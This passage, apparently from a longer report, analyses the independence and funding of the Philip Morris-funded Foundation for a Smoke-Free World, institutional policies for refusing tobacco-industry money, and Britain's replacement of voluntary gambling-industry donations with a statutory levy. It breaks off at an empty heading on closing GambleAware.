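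The critics' boycott probably weakened the board. The WHO and the deans of 17 North American public health schools refused to work with the foundation, and few tobacco-control experts would have wanted to join. Marian Jacobs, one of two board members with a medical background, resigned after "pressure and personal attacks", according to the minutes. The people left to supervise Yach were willing to accept tobacco money, and only one of them seemed to have worked on tobacco before.

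In September 2020 the foundation and the company also weakened the wording on independence. The original agreement said the foundation would be free from the company's "influence", while the new one said "improper influence" and allowed the two to exchange information. BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021) argues that this makes clear the foundation was not independent. That goes a little too far, because a donor and a charity may have innocent reasons to talk. But the new wording no longer ruled out all influence, and somebody had to decide whether it was improper.

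### How the company kept control of the money

According to Tobacco Tactics, Philip Morris International could stop paying the foundation if it changed its purpose or did not work "exclusively" on it. The directors could change the purpose by a two-thirds vote, but doing so at the start of 2020, to concentrate on helping people quit without substitutes, would have put the remaining $800 million at risk. Because the foundation stood to lose so much, the company did not need to interfere in individual grants to keep it working on harm reduction.

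The company also paid in instalments, and the amount depended on the foundation's "requirements and operations". The payments soon fell far below the original promise.

| Year | Original pledge ($ million) | Paid ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80 | 80 |
| 2019 | 80 | 80 |
| 2020 | 80 | 45 |
| 2021 | 80 | 40 |
| 2022 | 80 | 17.5 |
| 2023 | 80 | 140 |
| 2024–2029 | 480 | 0 |

The 2020 agreement reduced the total promised over the 12 years from $960 million to about $530 million. A later version let the foundation draw up to $35 million in 2022, but it received only the $17.5 million minimum. The large payment in 2023 ended the arrangement. According to tax returns for 2017 to 2023, the foundation received $407 million in total, or 42% of the original pledge.

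The foundation was in a poor position to resist these cuts because it never found another large donor. At first it said it expected money from other sources. A film director whose company worked on the launch named the Gates Foundation and Bloomberg's charity as likely donors, but both quickly denied it. By June 2020 the foundation said on its website only that it "may seek" other funding.

The company's cut reduced the foundation's income by nearly half in a single year. There is no public evidence that the company did this to punish the foundation for a particular grant or finding. It may have decided that a foundation most health bodies refused to work with was worth less to it.

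### Where the money went

Most of the analysis of the foundation's tax returns comes from its opponents. Researchers at the University of Bath run Tobacco Tactics, and Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaigns against tobacco, has supported the researchers and the watchdog group STOP. These critics don't profit from selling cigarettes, but they may choose the least flattering figures to defend their position. The returns are public, so the foundation could point out any errors.

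In 2018 the foundation spent $7.6 million on communications, almost a tenth of what the company paid it that year. Most of the communications money went to public relations firms, according to STOP (2019). In 2019 salaries, public relations and legal fees took almost a third of the foundation's $80 million budget. That combined figure is hard to interpret because a new research funder needs staff and lawyers. The mix of grantees is more informative. Only about one in six of the organisations it funded that year appeared to be part of a university or similar institution.

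The foundation said it would focus on poorer countries, but from 2020 to 2022 only about 8% of its available funding went to organisations there. In 2024 the share was 23%, the highest so far, according to STOP's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025). This method classifies grants by where the recipient is based, not where it works, so $2.8 million for a farming project in Malawi counts as American because the group running it is in the United States. Reclassifying that grant would raise the poorer countries' share to about 37%.

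A few recipients got a large part of the money. By 2024 the Centre of Excellence for the Acceleration of Harm Reduction, which began with a grant from the foundation in 2018, had received $18.4 million. Two other long-standing recipients, Knowledge-Action-Change and the Centre for Health Research and Education, had each received nearly $10 million.

### Whether the research suited the company

Legg and colleagues did the most thorough study of what the foundation produced. They followed it for four years from September 2017, collected more than 700 documents and other items, and compared these with a list of methods that tobacco, drug, oil and other companies had used to influence science. The list includes seven kinds of research that are "safe" for a company, such as studies that blame something other than its product or present the product as a solution. They found examples of all seven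 in articles the foundation had funded.

This result is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. One of the seven kinds is research on making a product less harmful instead of reducing its use, which describes almost any study of harm reduction. Legg and colleagues looked for examples of each kind but did not compare the articles with harm reduction research that had no tobacco money, so their study can't show how much the funding changed the conclusions. They did not claim that the foundation or its researchers intended to help the industry, and the public documents they mainly relied on would be unlikely to reveal secret instructions.

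They also found specific faults that are harder to excuse. One recipient told a New Zealand parliamentary committee that studies had not proved that cigarette smoke in cars causes disease, despite overwhelming evidence that second-hand smoke is harmful. A magazine the foundation funded said researchers had "conclusively debunked" the idea that e-cigarettes lead young people to smoke, but the paper it cited had concluded that the question was still open.

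Other problems concerned disclosure. In 2020 the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* published nine articles on the tobacco treaty, all by the foundation's staff or people it funded. The editor-in-chief's consultancy had received $100,000 from the foundation, and the guest editor, Sudhanshu Patwardhan, ran a company that the foundation also funded. The journal declared neither connection. Its publisher later attached a warning to all nine articles, citing "credible concerns" over how the journal had handled them.

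Patwardhan also wrote an article for another journal, *BJGP Open*. The article stated that neither he nor his company had received tobacco industry funding. *Correction* (2021) added that the company had received grants from the foundation, which Philip Morris International funded. He said he had received no money for the article itself. But readers of the original would not have known about the connection, and a journal that refuses tobacco money could easily miss it when it comes through a foundation.

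Critics have also noted how often the company and the foundation's allies took the same position. In April 2019, Philip Morris International and Knowledge-Action-Change both submitted evidence against a proposed ban on newer nicotine products in Hong Kong. They may have coordinated, but people who sincerely believed that these products save lives would also have opposed the ban. A former employee alleged in a 2021 lawsuit that the foundation was doing the tobacco industry's bidding. The foundation asked the court to dismiss the case and then settled it, so no court ruled on her claim.

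### The final payment and the new name

Yach's departure was announced in October 2021. Two years later the foundation appointed Cliff Douglas, who had worked against smoking for the American Cancer Society, and said that its agreement with Philip Morris International was over. The company had paid $17.5 million in July 2023 and now added a final $122.5 million, completing the $140 million for that year.

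The final payment equaled seven more years of funding at the $17.5 million minimum, or three and a half at the $35 million maximum. If the agreement had run to 2029 on those terms, the company would have owed between $105 million and $210 million. It therefore paid early, and somewhat more than the minimum, but was freed from any further obligation. Douglas negotiated the split before taking the job, and the terms of the negotiation remain private.

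In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would no longer seek or accept money from tobacco companies or makers of non-medicinal nicotine products. It then put $121.5 million into corporate bonds and $5.2 million into US government securities. In June 2025 Douglas left during a restructuring that cut other jobs and closed the physical headquarters. Heidi Goldstein, the chief legal officer, became president.

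The foundation's latest accounts, filed in May 2026, show that it still depends on the company's money. Its investments earned about $5.7 million in 2025, while its one new donor gave $5,585, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*. Its assets fell from $129.3 million to $115.4 million that year. If they keep falling by the same amount each year, they will last a little over eight years.

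### Whether a lump sum made it independent

Douglas told Vaping Post that he had made Philip Morris International "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away". Because the money came as a lump sum, the foundation can now fund a study that reflects badly on IQOS without risking next year's income, as it would have when the company paid in instalments. Corporate Accountability's *Once a front group, always a front group* (2023), however, argues that the foundation will always belong to the company. But the Rockefeller funds, whose money came from oil, campaigned against Exxon, so a foundation can act against the industry that its money came from.

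The Rockefellers' charities had generations to move away from the company and had their own views about what to do with the money. Global Action kept its purpose, many of its grants and some of its leaders from the years when Philip Morris International funded it. Goldstein had been one of two interim presidents in that period. The five organisations Global Action first funded in 2024 were all to work on harm reduction or on the industry's "reduced-risk" products.

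None of this proves that the company still controls the foundation, since people who believe in harm reduction would go on funding it anyway. But the company helped choose the foundation's purpose and first board, and a lump sum does not reverse those choices. A fairer test is what the directors do now that they can change the purpose without losing money. They could fund research on quitting nicotine altogether, or on how Philip Morris International markets cigarettes, and let outside experts choose the projects. The foundation has added a programme called "cessation education", but STOP found that it included two of the foundation's oldest recipients, Knowledge-Action-Change and the Centre for Health Research and Education.

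The foundation's ban on tobacco money is also easy to reverse, because it is a policy, not a bylaw. The temptation to reverse it will grow as the foundation's assets run down, unless it finds other donors. The bylaws still allow the foundation to exchange information with any third party, including tobacco companies.

Its new conflict of interest policy has a more obvious gap. People must disclose a stake in a tobacco or nicotine company only if they own at least 5% of it. STOP's *Foundation For A Smoke-Free World Tax Return Suggests Little Has Changed* (2024) notes that a slightly smaller stake in a major tobacco company would be worth billions of dollars. Hardly anyone at a small foundation is that rich, but a director could have $500,000 of retirement savings in Philip Morris International and not have to disclose it. The 5% threshold doesn't account for the size of a holding relative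 to the director's own wealth, which is what matters for the director's judgement.

The foundation has not always been open about its past. In 2024 a lobbying firm contacted British public health experts on its behalf to discuss possible grants. In one email, the firm described Global Action as "newly formed", although it had been making grants under its old name for years.

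## Rules for refusing industry money

Many of the health bodies that refused to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World objected to the source of its money without waiting to see its grants. A refusal policy turns that kind of objection into a written rule against taking money from, or working with, a named kind of funder. The institution then doesn't have to judge each offer when a researcher badly wants the money.

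### The tobacco treaty and the WHO

The WHO announced on September 28, 2017 that it would not partner with the foundation, and it told governments not to either (WHO, 2017). Philip Morris International had announced its support for the foundation fifteen days earlier. The WHO relied on Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty, which obliges governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests.

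Because the article is only one sentence long, the treaty's members adopted guidelines in 2008 for applying it. The WHO says that under these guidelines, governments should limit their dealings with the industry and refuse contributions from it or from "those working to further its interests". That last phrase let the WHO apply the guidelines to a foundation that sold no tobacco.

The article is binding, but the WHO text only encourages countries to follow the guidelines "to the extent possible" under national law. Compliance is patchy. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) reports that tobacco companies' charitable activities still helped them reach senior officials. Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation support the index, so it comes from the industry's opponents.

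Article 5.3 is addressed to governments, so it doesn't cover most people who might seek a research grant. *There is no place for Tobacco Industry sponsorship in Continuing Professional Development* quotes a separate set of treaty guidelines, under which academics and professional associations should take no direct or indirect tobacco funding. Universities still have to write that into their own rules.

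### Deans, research funders and journals

On January 25, 2018, the deans of leading North American public health schools said they would not take the foundation's money or pursue work with it (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2018). *North American public health schools decline funding from tobacco funded foundation* (Dyer, 2018) reports that the number of schools had grown from 17 to 19 by February 5. Deans in Hong Kong made a similar promise that also covered the foundation's affiliates, the University of Hong Kong reported.

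Research funders can put more pressure on a university than a dean can by issuing a statement, because funders can withhold other grants. Utrecht University had accepted money from PMI IMPACT, a $100 million fund that Philip Morris International launched in 2016, to study tobacco smuggling. In 2017 KWF, a Dutch cancer research charity, changed its funding guidelines. Utrecht's board discussed the grant with KWF that October and agreed to accept no more money from the tobacco industry or bodies linked to it.

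In January 2018 a Dutch cancer specialists' association demanded that Utrecht University end the existing grant immediately. The board refused in a letter, *Acceptatie onderzoeksgeld van tabaksindustrie* (2018), arguing that the study's independence was well enough protected and that reducing smuggling would benefit public health. Utrecht's ban, which began with the charity's rules, therefore applied at first only to future grants.

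Some journals also refuse to publish research funded by tobacco companies, according to *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*, a 2009 article by Cohen, Zeller and colleagues. Derek Yach said his foundation met the article's tests.

Disapproval of tobacco money is much more common than rules against it. Knoester, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Academic collaborations and public health*, studied Dutch universities' ties to the tobacco industry to draw lessons for fossil fuels, expecting to find a model to copy. Roeters (2025), in *Universiteiten nog altijd onder invloed van tabakslobby*, reported that the study's first results included at least 25 ties from the previous twenty years, and that at least nine of the 15 Dutch institutions had no explicit ban.

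### What a refusal policy has to settle

A university's ban on tobacco money may not make clear which funders it covers. In *Conflicted and confused?*, Collin, Wright and colleagues (2021) reviewed the public policies of 24 leading British universities. They found that a policy stating only that the university takes no tobacco research money leaves basic questions open, such as whether it covers the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World or an e-cigarette maker not owned by a tobacco company.

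If a rule names only companies, they can easily avoid it by giving through a subsidiary or a foundation. A better rule applies to the original source of the money. The Colorado School of Public Health took this approach when it treated the foundation's grants as equivalent to tobacco money, and CU Anschutz's *Why the Colorado School of Public Health Will Refuse Big Tobacco Money* gives its reasons.

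Industry employees are harder to deal with, because their tie may be a salary, which a ban on industry grants would not cover. Roeters describes one such case, a research manager at Philip Morris International who was also an associate professor at the University of Twente from 2013 to 2024. He published papers, mainly on e-cigarettes, and applied for patents related to vaping. He said his university research was basic mathematics and had nothing to do with consumer products or patents.

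Roeters also mentions a professor of pension law in Amsterdam who chaired a legal advisory committee for British American Tobacco's pension fund. The university replied that the fund was a separate legal entity. The tie should be disclosed, but it seems unlikely to distort research on pensions, let alone on smoking. Under a sensible policy, universities would check whether a person's outside job bears on their university work.

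Former employees no longer depend on the company for a salary, though they may keep shares or hope to return. A policy could bar them for a few years from judging research on their old employer. A lifetime ban on working with them would be a mistake, since they may know things about the company that people who never worked there don't.

The policy must also specify what it bars. The Harvard School of Public Health decided in 2002 to accept no grant or other transfer of value from tobacco manufacturers. York University in England rules out any relationship with them. Many policies mention only research funding, so they don't bar scholarships, student placements or gifts. The Dutch ties included master's theses supervised by industry staff and sponsorship of student societies.

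The broadest bans can stop useful work. Thomas Eissenberg, one of Cohen's co-authors, disclosed that the manufacturer RJ Reynolds had given him free smokeless tobacco to test in his laboratory. The company had no say in the tests or the reporting. A strict ban on transfers of value might forbid this, but scientists may need a company's help to test its product or study its data. A narrower rule could allow samples and data as long as the company has no control over the results.

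Conferences also need a rule about industry money. At a scientific meeting in 2004, two posters acknowledged funding from Philip Morris. The society's leaders expressed regret and endorsed a position statement, *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004). If they had set a rule before the meeting, the researchers would have known whether they could present tobacco-funded work.

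Few refusals seem to have an end date. The deans refused a foundation that has since separated from Philip Morris International and changed its name, and their statement gives little guidance on whether to refuse it now. A policy could require a review every few years and list the changes a foundation would have to make to end the ban, such as appointing a new board and getting most of its income from other sources.

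Somebody also has to decide doubtful cases. Oxford's conflict of interest policy relies on researchers to recognise and disclose their own conflicts, which Collin and colleagues say makes them "investigator, judge, and jury". The London School of Economics sends proposals involving certain industries to a higher level of ethical review, and Utrecht set up committees after the dispute over its grant. A committee takes longer to decide, but its members don't lose their own project if they refuse the money.

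Monitoring industry grants may deter a company even without a ban. Philip Morris had paid for 470 research projects at about 60 US medical schools over eight years. It ended the programme after the University of California decided to monitor such grants on its ten campuses, according to *Philip Morris Stubs Out Tobacco Research* (Whitty, 2008). The timing suggests that the company disliked the scrutiny, though it may have had other reasons to stop.

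### Whether sponsorship changes findings

The case for refusing tobacco money depends partly on comparisons of studies with and without it. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, a review of the industry's tactics, cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. In that analysis, 95.1% of studies by researchers with no financial conflict of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of studies funded by the tobacco industry. Similarly, early industry-linked studies of second-hand smoke overwhelmingly concluded that it was harmless, according to Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence*.

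The gap in the e-cigarette studies is very large, though the industry-funded group may have been small (one study in 13 would give 7.7%). The cause of the gap is unclear. Companies may choose scientists who already think the products are safe. They may also ask easier questions, such as whether e-cigarettes are less harmful than cigarettes instead of whether they are harmful at all.

Selective publication could produce the same figure even if every study were honest. Suppose a company pays for 24 sound studies, and half of them find harm. If it lets researchers publish all 12 studies that found no harm but only one that did, one in 13 published studies will report harm.

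The right remedy depends on the cause. A guarantee of freedom to publish would deal with the suppressed studies, but not with a company that asks only easy questions. Refusing the money deals with both problems, but it also loses the good studies. It also wouldn't change the views of a scientist who already believed that e-cigarettes were safe.

There is also direct evidence of what tobacco companies did. In 2006, US federal judge Gladys Kessler found that they had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* used the industry's internal files to trace its influence on a study of second-hand smoke. Without such files, the case for refusing another industry's money has to rely more on comparisons like the one for e-cigarettes.

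### Cohen's criteria

A research programme might be able to take industry money without giving the industry control. Cohen and colleagues developed their criteria after a 2007 workshop of 30 people. Some of them accepted tobacco money, while others opposed anyone in their field taking it. One co-author worked for a firm that advised a maker of stop-smoking treatments, and the article discloses this conflict of interest.

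Seven of the eight criteria concern the integrity of the research:

- The programme chooses projects openly, using peer reviewers who do not work for the industry.
- Researchers compete for the money on scientific merit.
- They own their data and are free to publish.
- The industry does not set the research agenda.
- An independent board runs the programme without needing the sponsor's approval.
- A written policy on conflicts of interest covers applicants and reviewers, and somebody enforces it.
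- The sponsor gains as little good publicity as possible at the expense of public health.

The eighth is feasibility, meaning whether anyone is likely to set up such a programme. Cohen and colleagues also recommended that outside experts review any programme about every five years and publish a report.

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World met some of these criteria on paper, such as freedom to publish. It did badly on the research agenda, which its charter and its agreement with the company tied to harm reduction. Its scientific committee was also far less independent of the board than Cohen and colleagues wanted.

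The foundation also failed a condition they set for any third party handling voluntary tobacco money, namely that it must not depend solely on the industry for its existence. Their example of a successful third party was the Health Effects Institute, which receives money from both car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Sponsors can comment on its research plan, but its research committee makes the final decisions. Contracts usually last five years, so a sponsor that dislikes a result can't immediately stop paying.

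After the foundation cut its tie to the company, some of the same researchers tried the test again in *PMI-funded foundation for a smoke-free world* (2024). They concluded that a thorough assessment was impossible because the foundation had not announced critical details of its governance and decision-making. An applicant seeking an exception to a refusal policy ought to supply that information first.

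### Objections to refusing

Refusing industry money can deprive the public of useful research. Eissenberg has argued that tobacco companies should pay for tests of their own products, because otherwise taxpayers and charities subsidise the industry. In a brief on tobacco money at the university, the Academic Senate of the University of California, San Francisco, accepted that some industry-funded research was high quality. But it added that the better work tended to study causes of disease other than tobacco, which helped the companies by drawing attention away from cigarettes.

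Eissenberg's argument is a good reason to make companies pay for research, but not a reason to let them choose the scientists. Cohen and colleagues thought his kind of research would be more acceptable if the money came through an independent body or a legal order. Supporters of a ban should admit that some worthwhile studies will not happen until such a body exists.

The boycott seems to have made it harder for the foundation to spend its money. In 2018 it spent $6.46 million on grants and left $47.45 million unspent, according to The Union, an organisation that works against smoking. A new foundation would probably spend slowly anyway, but the trade publication TobaccoIntelligence reported that people involved privately admitted the foundation sometimes struggled to give money away. Even so, it had approved $156 million in grants by January 2020, according to *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free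 World after two years* (Etter, 2020), so many researchers were still willing to take its money.

A ban can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. The psychiatry department at the University of Cape Town agreed to take more than R1 million from the foundation (Mail & Guardian, *Big Tobacco’s R1m for UCT stubbed out*, 2019). The foundation had paid R300,000, or about €18,000, by the time its tax return made the deal public (Génération Sans Tabac, *University of Cape Town courted by Philip Morris International*, 2020). The contract was cancelled, but other donors then refused to work with the university's tobacco control unit, Medical Brief reported.

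That was unfair to the unit, because a different department had made the deal. It was also a poor way to reduce smoking. A funder can avoid this by applying its ban only to the project or team that took the money, and by stating what a university can do to have the ban lifted. If cancelling a contract doesn't lift the ban, other universities have less reason to cancel theirs.

Industry money can escape a ban by passing through intermediaries. *Keep it a secret*, an analysis of leaked documents, found evidence that Philip Morris's Japanese affiliate had used another company to pay for a university study of quitting smoking. The academics did not declare the connection when they published. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was a more open intermediary, but Legg and colleagues argue that it too made journals' rules on tobacco money ineffective.

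Even court orders left this gap. US litigation forced the tobacco industry to dissolve its main research bodies and barred the companies involved from creating similar ones, but the BMJ article on the foundation explains that Philip Morris International was not a party to the case. A refusal policy can close part of the gap by requiring applicants to name the original source of their money. This requirement can't catch someone who lies, but it makes lying a clear breach that the university or journal can punish.

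The philosophical objection to refusing industry money is that a finding is true or false regardless of who paid for it. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* approves of health bodies having rejected the foundation entirely because of its funding and its role as a proxy for the industry, without judging its specific arguments. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to accept a grant, because the institution has to choose before there are any findings to judge, but it would be a bad way to decide whether e-cigarettes help people quit smoking.

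The objection is much stronger against journals that refuse to publish industry-funded studies, because they may keep a sound study from readers who could have judged it for themselves. The article on the 16 Cities study suggests a milder rule that requires researchers to disclose what the sponsor paid and what it did in running the study and writing the paper. Disclosure has weaknesses, particularly when money arrives through an intermediary, but a ban has the same problem.

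### Who could afford to refuse

Researchers can refuse industry money more easily when they have other sources of funding. Tobacco researchers could apply to the US National Institutes of Health, which invested $40 million in a programme of research and training in poorer countries. According to *Research to stop tobacco deaths*, the programme produced 405 peer-reviewed papers. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Gates and Rockefeller foundations also supported work on tobacco.

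This was enough to make a boycott possible, but it wasn't much money. The $40 million was half of what Philip Morris International had promised its foundation for a single year. Tobacco caused almost 30% of US cancer deaths, yet the National Cancer Institute spent only 2.3% of its 2003 budget on tobacco research. A WHO publication attributes the recurring conflicts of interest in this field to a shortage of public and nonprofit money. In TabakNee's *Dr. Derek Yach* (2017), Yach complained of the same shortage in countries outside the United States and Britain. The deans of famous American schools gave up far less by refusing industry money than a researcher in a poor country would have.

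Universities can also have a financial reason to refuse tobacco money, because taking a small tobacco grant may lose them larger ones from cancer charities. Fossil fuel money is harder to give up because other funders apply less of this pressure. Campaigners at Dutch universities had to answer worries about academic freedom and about losing income during budget cuts, according to *Toward a fossil free research norm in Dutch higher education*. VU Amsterdam cut its ties to the fossil fuel industry anyway, and support for the policy then grew, according to Leiden University's *What can universities learn from their ties with the tobacco industry?* (2026).

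British universities have been more willing to sell shares than to turn down grants. Collin and colleagues found several that had restricted their investments in industries such as fossil fuels and arms, but none that had introduced matching limits on the income it accepted. A university can replace shares in a day, but losing a grant may mean dismissing staff.

California taxes tobacco and spends part of the revenue on research, so it doesn't have to ask the companies for money. Cohen and colleagues thought this arrangement could score very highly on every criterion except feasibility. The companies can't withdraw the money if they dislike the results, and they get almost no credit for paying it. The difficulty is persuading legislators to pass the tax and keep the industry off the committees that spend the revenue.

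## From voluntary donations to a compulsory levy in British gambling

Britain relied for years on donations from gambling companies to fund research on gambling harm and treatment for it, whereas California funds tobacco research with a tax. In April 2025 the government replaced the donations with a compulsory levy. Gambling companies still pay for the same kind of work, but the charge is set by law and they do not choose which bodies receive the money.

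### How the voluntary system worked

The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, required companies to give money every year to at least one approved organisation working on gambling harm. Each company chose the organisation and the amount. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that paid other organisations for treatment, education and research. It received £50 million in the year to March 2024, according to SBC News' *GambleAware publishes first RET contributions ahead of statutory levy change* (2024). GamCare, which runs the national helpline, received the next largest amount, £2.9 million in direct donations.

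GambleAware asked companies to donate at least 0.1% of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings, but could not require it. Donations in the first half of 2021/22 ranged from £7 to £4 million, according to UK Fundraising's *GambleAware received donations & pledges totalling £10.6m*.

The charity's income varied widely from year to year. The figures below come from GambleAware's *How we are funded* and, for the last year, its *Annual Report and Financial Statements*. Regulatory settlements are payments companies made after the Commission raised concerns about their conduct.

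| Year to March | Voluntary donations (£ million) | Regulatory settlements (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19.1 | 8.8 |
| 2022 | 34.7 | 0 |
| 2023 | 46.5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 49.5 | 33.5 |
| 2025 | 27.4, including settlements | |

Most of the rise came from the four largest operators, which had promised to increase their giving in steps from 0.1% to 1% of their yield. GambleAware reported that they gave £46.6 million in 2023/24, or 94% of the voluntary donations. Their four-year promise ended in March 2024. The following year, with the levy approaching, they gave less, and voluntary donations fell by at least 44%.

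If the four had given only the 0.1% minimum in 2023/24, they would still have met GambleAware's published request, but its donations would have been about £7.6 million instead of £49.5 million. Most donations arrived between January and March. From April to June 2024, the charity received £294,723 from operators while spending about £12 million a quarter.

### What researchers said about the money

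*Fair Game* (Cassidy, Loussouarn and Pisac, 2013) is the fullest account of how this money affected research. It draws on interviews with 109 researchers, policymakers and industry staff in Britain and abroad. GambleAware, then called the Responsible Gambling Trust, had about £5 million a year and planned to spend 10% of it on research. Its chairman also chaired the bookmakers' trade association, and had written that problem gambling was "about the individual and not any specific gambling product". Of the 27 interviewees who discussed the trust, 18 seriously doubted its independence. Eleven researchers said they would not consider applying to it, though for some of them this was only because they thought the grants were too small.

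Interviewees more often described influence over the research questions than over the results. Funders usually asked for research on problem gamblers and how to help them, and academics who needed grants wrote proposals to match. This left less money for studying the games or the government's policies. One Australian academic said the fact that "they set the questions" mattered more than interference in the results.

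The companies also controlled most of the useful data, including records of what each customer did, and they refused or ignored most requests from researchers. A psychologist spent months trying to borrow a gambling machine for his laboratory. One woman in the industry said she put researchers off by telling them how much she had enjoyed talking to them and suggesting they arrange something next year, which "works every time". Economists had less trouble, partly because they seldom recommended restrictions.

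Interviews are good evidence of how a system works but can't show how often each problem occurs. Some interviewees had sat on industry-funded panels that they considered fully independent. Cassidy and Loussouarn had themselves received about £90,000 from a programme that the trust ran jointly with a public research council. They disclosed this and added that, near the end of the project, the trust had asked Cassidy to submit press releases for approval, which she declined to do.

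Later research found little sign that industry money changed reported results. *Treatment of harmful gambling*, a review of British studies, cites analyses in which industry-funded gambling studies were no more likely than others to confirm their hypotheses. This offers some reassurance about honesty, in contrast to the large gap in the e-cigarette studies. But a confirmed hypothesis doesn't necessarily favour the industry, and these analyses cannot show which questions went unstudied.

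By then the system also had a safeguard against companies choosing the research questions. In *Assessing potential brief screening questions for use within different social care‐related contexts*, Forward, Bramley and colleagues declared that some of them had received GambleAware grants, but said the Gambling Commission decided what research to fund. The regulator could therefore protect researchers from donors' preferences, although it couldn't make donors give more.

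### The health service refuses the money

NHS England ran specialist gambling clinics that GambleAware partly funded. In February 2022 the NHS announced that it would stop taking the charity's money from April 1. Claire Murdoch, its mental health director, explained in *Letter to GambleAware from Claire Murdoch* (2022) that patients had expressed concern about using services the industry paid for, and that clinicians saw a conflict of interest. She also thanked GambleAware for three years of funding, which had let the NHS open services faster than it otherwise could have.

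The NHS lost little money by refusing. Its clinics had received £1.2 million of the £16 million that the industry gave GambleAware between April and December 2021, according to BBC News' *NHS stops taking gambling funds to treat addiction*. Vixio's *NHS To Sever Gambling Sector Funding* dates the £1.2 million to the year before and says it covered less than half of the clinics' costs. The NHS could replace the money from general taxation, which most charities in the field could not do.

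In a response that Vixio also quotes, the industry compared gambling companies favourably with the alcohol industry, "which hands the NHS the bill". The donations had given the companies a good argument to use in public. Cohen and her colleagues' criteria for tobacco money are meant to limit this kind of publicity.

### The complaint to the charity regulator

In March 2024 Annie Ashton, whose husband took his own life because of gambling harm, and the campaigner Will Prochaska complained about GambleAware to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They argued that the charity's long reliance on the industry had led it to base all its activities on the industry's view of the problem. Good Law Project, which supported the complaint, describes it in *Charity Commission opens investigation into GambleAware* (2024).

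The Charity Commission opened a case and closed it that July. It said GambleAware's trustees were taking appropriate steps to ensure their independence, and gave them advice, according to Civil Society's *Charity regulator assured of GambleAware’s independence and closes case* (2024). GambleAware quoted the regulator as saying it was satisfied that industry funding did not affect decisions about the charity's activities. Good Law Project replied that this conflicted with the NHS's refusal to take the money.

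The two decisions do not necessarily conflict, because they addressed different concerns. The Charity Commission checked whether the trustees had proper procedures and were pursuing the charity's purposes, and it found no breach. The NHS was responding to patients who disliked the source of the money. A charity can follow its rules and still lose the trust of people it wants to help. Its trustees may also sincerely hold a view of gambling that happens to suit their donors.

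### GambleAware's defence

GambleAware said that its governance gave the industry no influence over its work and that it had called for a compulsory levy since 2017. Few charities ask the government to abolish their main source of income, so this call is good evidence that GambleAware was not simply protecting its donors. But it was probably not asking to close, since its annual report shows that it had expected to continue its main programmes with levy money.

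The charity's strongest defence was its record in treatment. In 2024/25 it spent £37.7 million on treatment, £7.4 million on education and prevention, and £3.8 million on research. It reported that nine in ten patients improved after completing treatment and that half of users were seen within five days of referral. The improvement figure excludes patients who dropped out, and some of those who improved might have done so without treatment. But thousands of people received free help each year, and the charity's critics had no other source of funding for it.

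GambleAware also made some proposals that operators would probably dislike. In May 2024, after research with more than 7,000 participants, it recommended replacing the slogan "Take Time To Think" with evidence-based health warnings. The government had already consulted on the levy, so the charity had less to lose by annoying its donors than a few years earlier.

### Who pays the levy

Researchers had long wanted a levy that the industry could not control. *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* proposed charging companies 1% of their earnings and giving the research money to an independent body such as the Medical Research Council. Cassidy and colleagues had also recommended a levy run by research councils.

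The government first proposed a levy of 1% for online operators and 0.4% for betting shops. It then raised both rates to increase the levy's expected revenue from £84 million to between £90 million and £100 million a year, according to Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators*. Small bookmakers argued that they should pay less, especially since the proposed rate for arcades was only 0.1%. The original plan would have charged companies only on yield above £500,000. Under the final rules, the Gambling Commission collects from every licensed operator whose bill is at least £10.

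The final rates appear in the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*.

| Type of licence | Rate |
|---|---|
| Most online operators; gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| On-course bookmakers, adult gaming centres and bingo halls | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, machine technical licences, and society and local authority lotteries | 0.1% |

The rates apply to the previous year's gross gambling yield, except that lotteries pay on what they keep after prizes and good causes. The National Lottery is exempt because it operates under its own law. Companies can still donate, but donations do not reduce the levy they owe, as Bird & Bird's *Gambling Commission issues new guidance on the statutory levy* notes.

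Suppose a company had a yield of £150 million online and £37.5 million in betting shops in the nine months from July 2024, the period used for most operators' first bill. The Commission scaled these figures up to a full year, which gives £200 million and £50 million. The company would have owed 1.1% of £200 million, or £2.2 million, plus 0.5% of £50 million, or £250,000. Its total bill would have been £2.45 million, due by October 1, 2025.

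Half of that money, £1.225 million, goes to treatment through NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments. Another 30%, or £735,000, pays for prevention. The health department's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) spends the English part, and the Scottish and Welsh governments spend the rest. The remaining £490,000 goes to research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency.

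The same company would have given £250,000 at GambleAware's 0.1% minimum. If it had been one of the four large donors giving 1%, it would have given £2.5 million, slightly more than it now owes. So the levy may have changed little in how much the biggest donors pay. If they did give 1% in 2023/24, their combined yield was about £4.7 billion, and the levy on it would be at most £51 million.

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, so the other companies probably paid nearly £70 million of it. In 2023/24 they had given GambleAware £2.9 million, plus whatever they gave to other charities. Yields have changed since then, so this is a rough estimate, but the gap is far too large for growth to explain, and most companies had been giving very little before the levy.

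### Closing GambleAware

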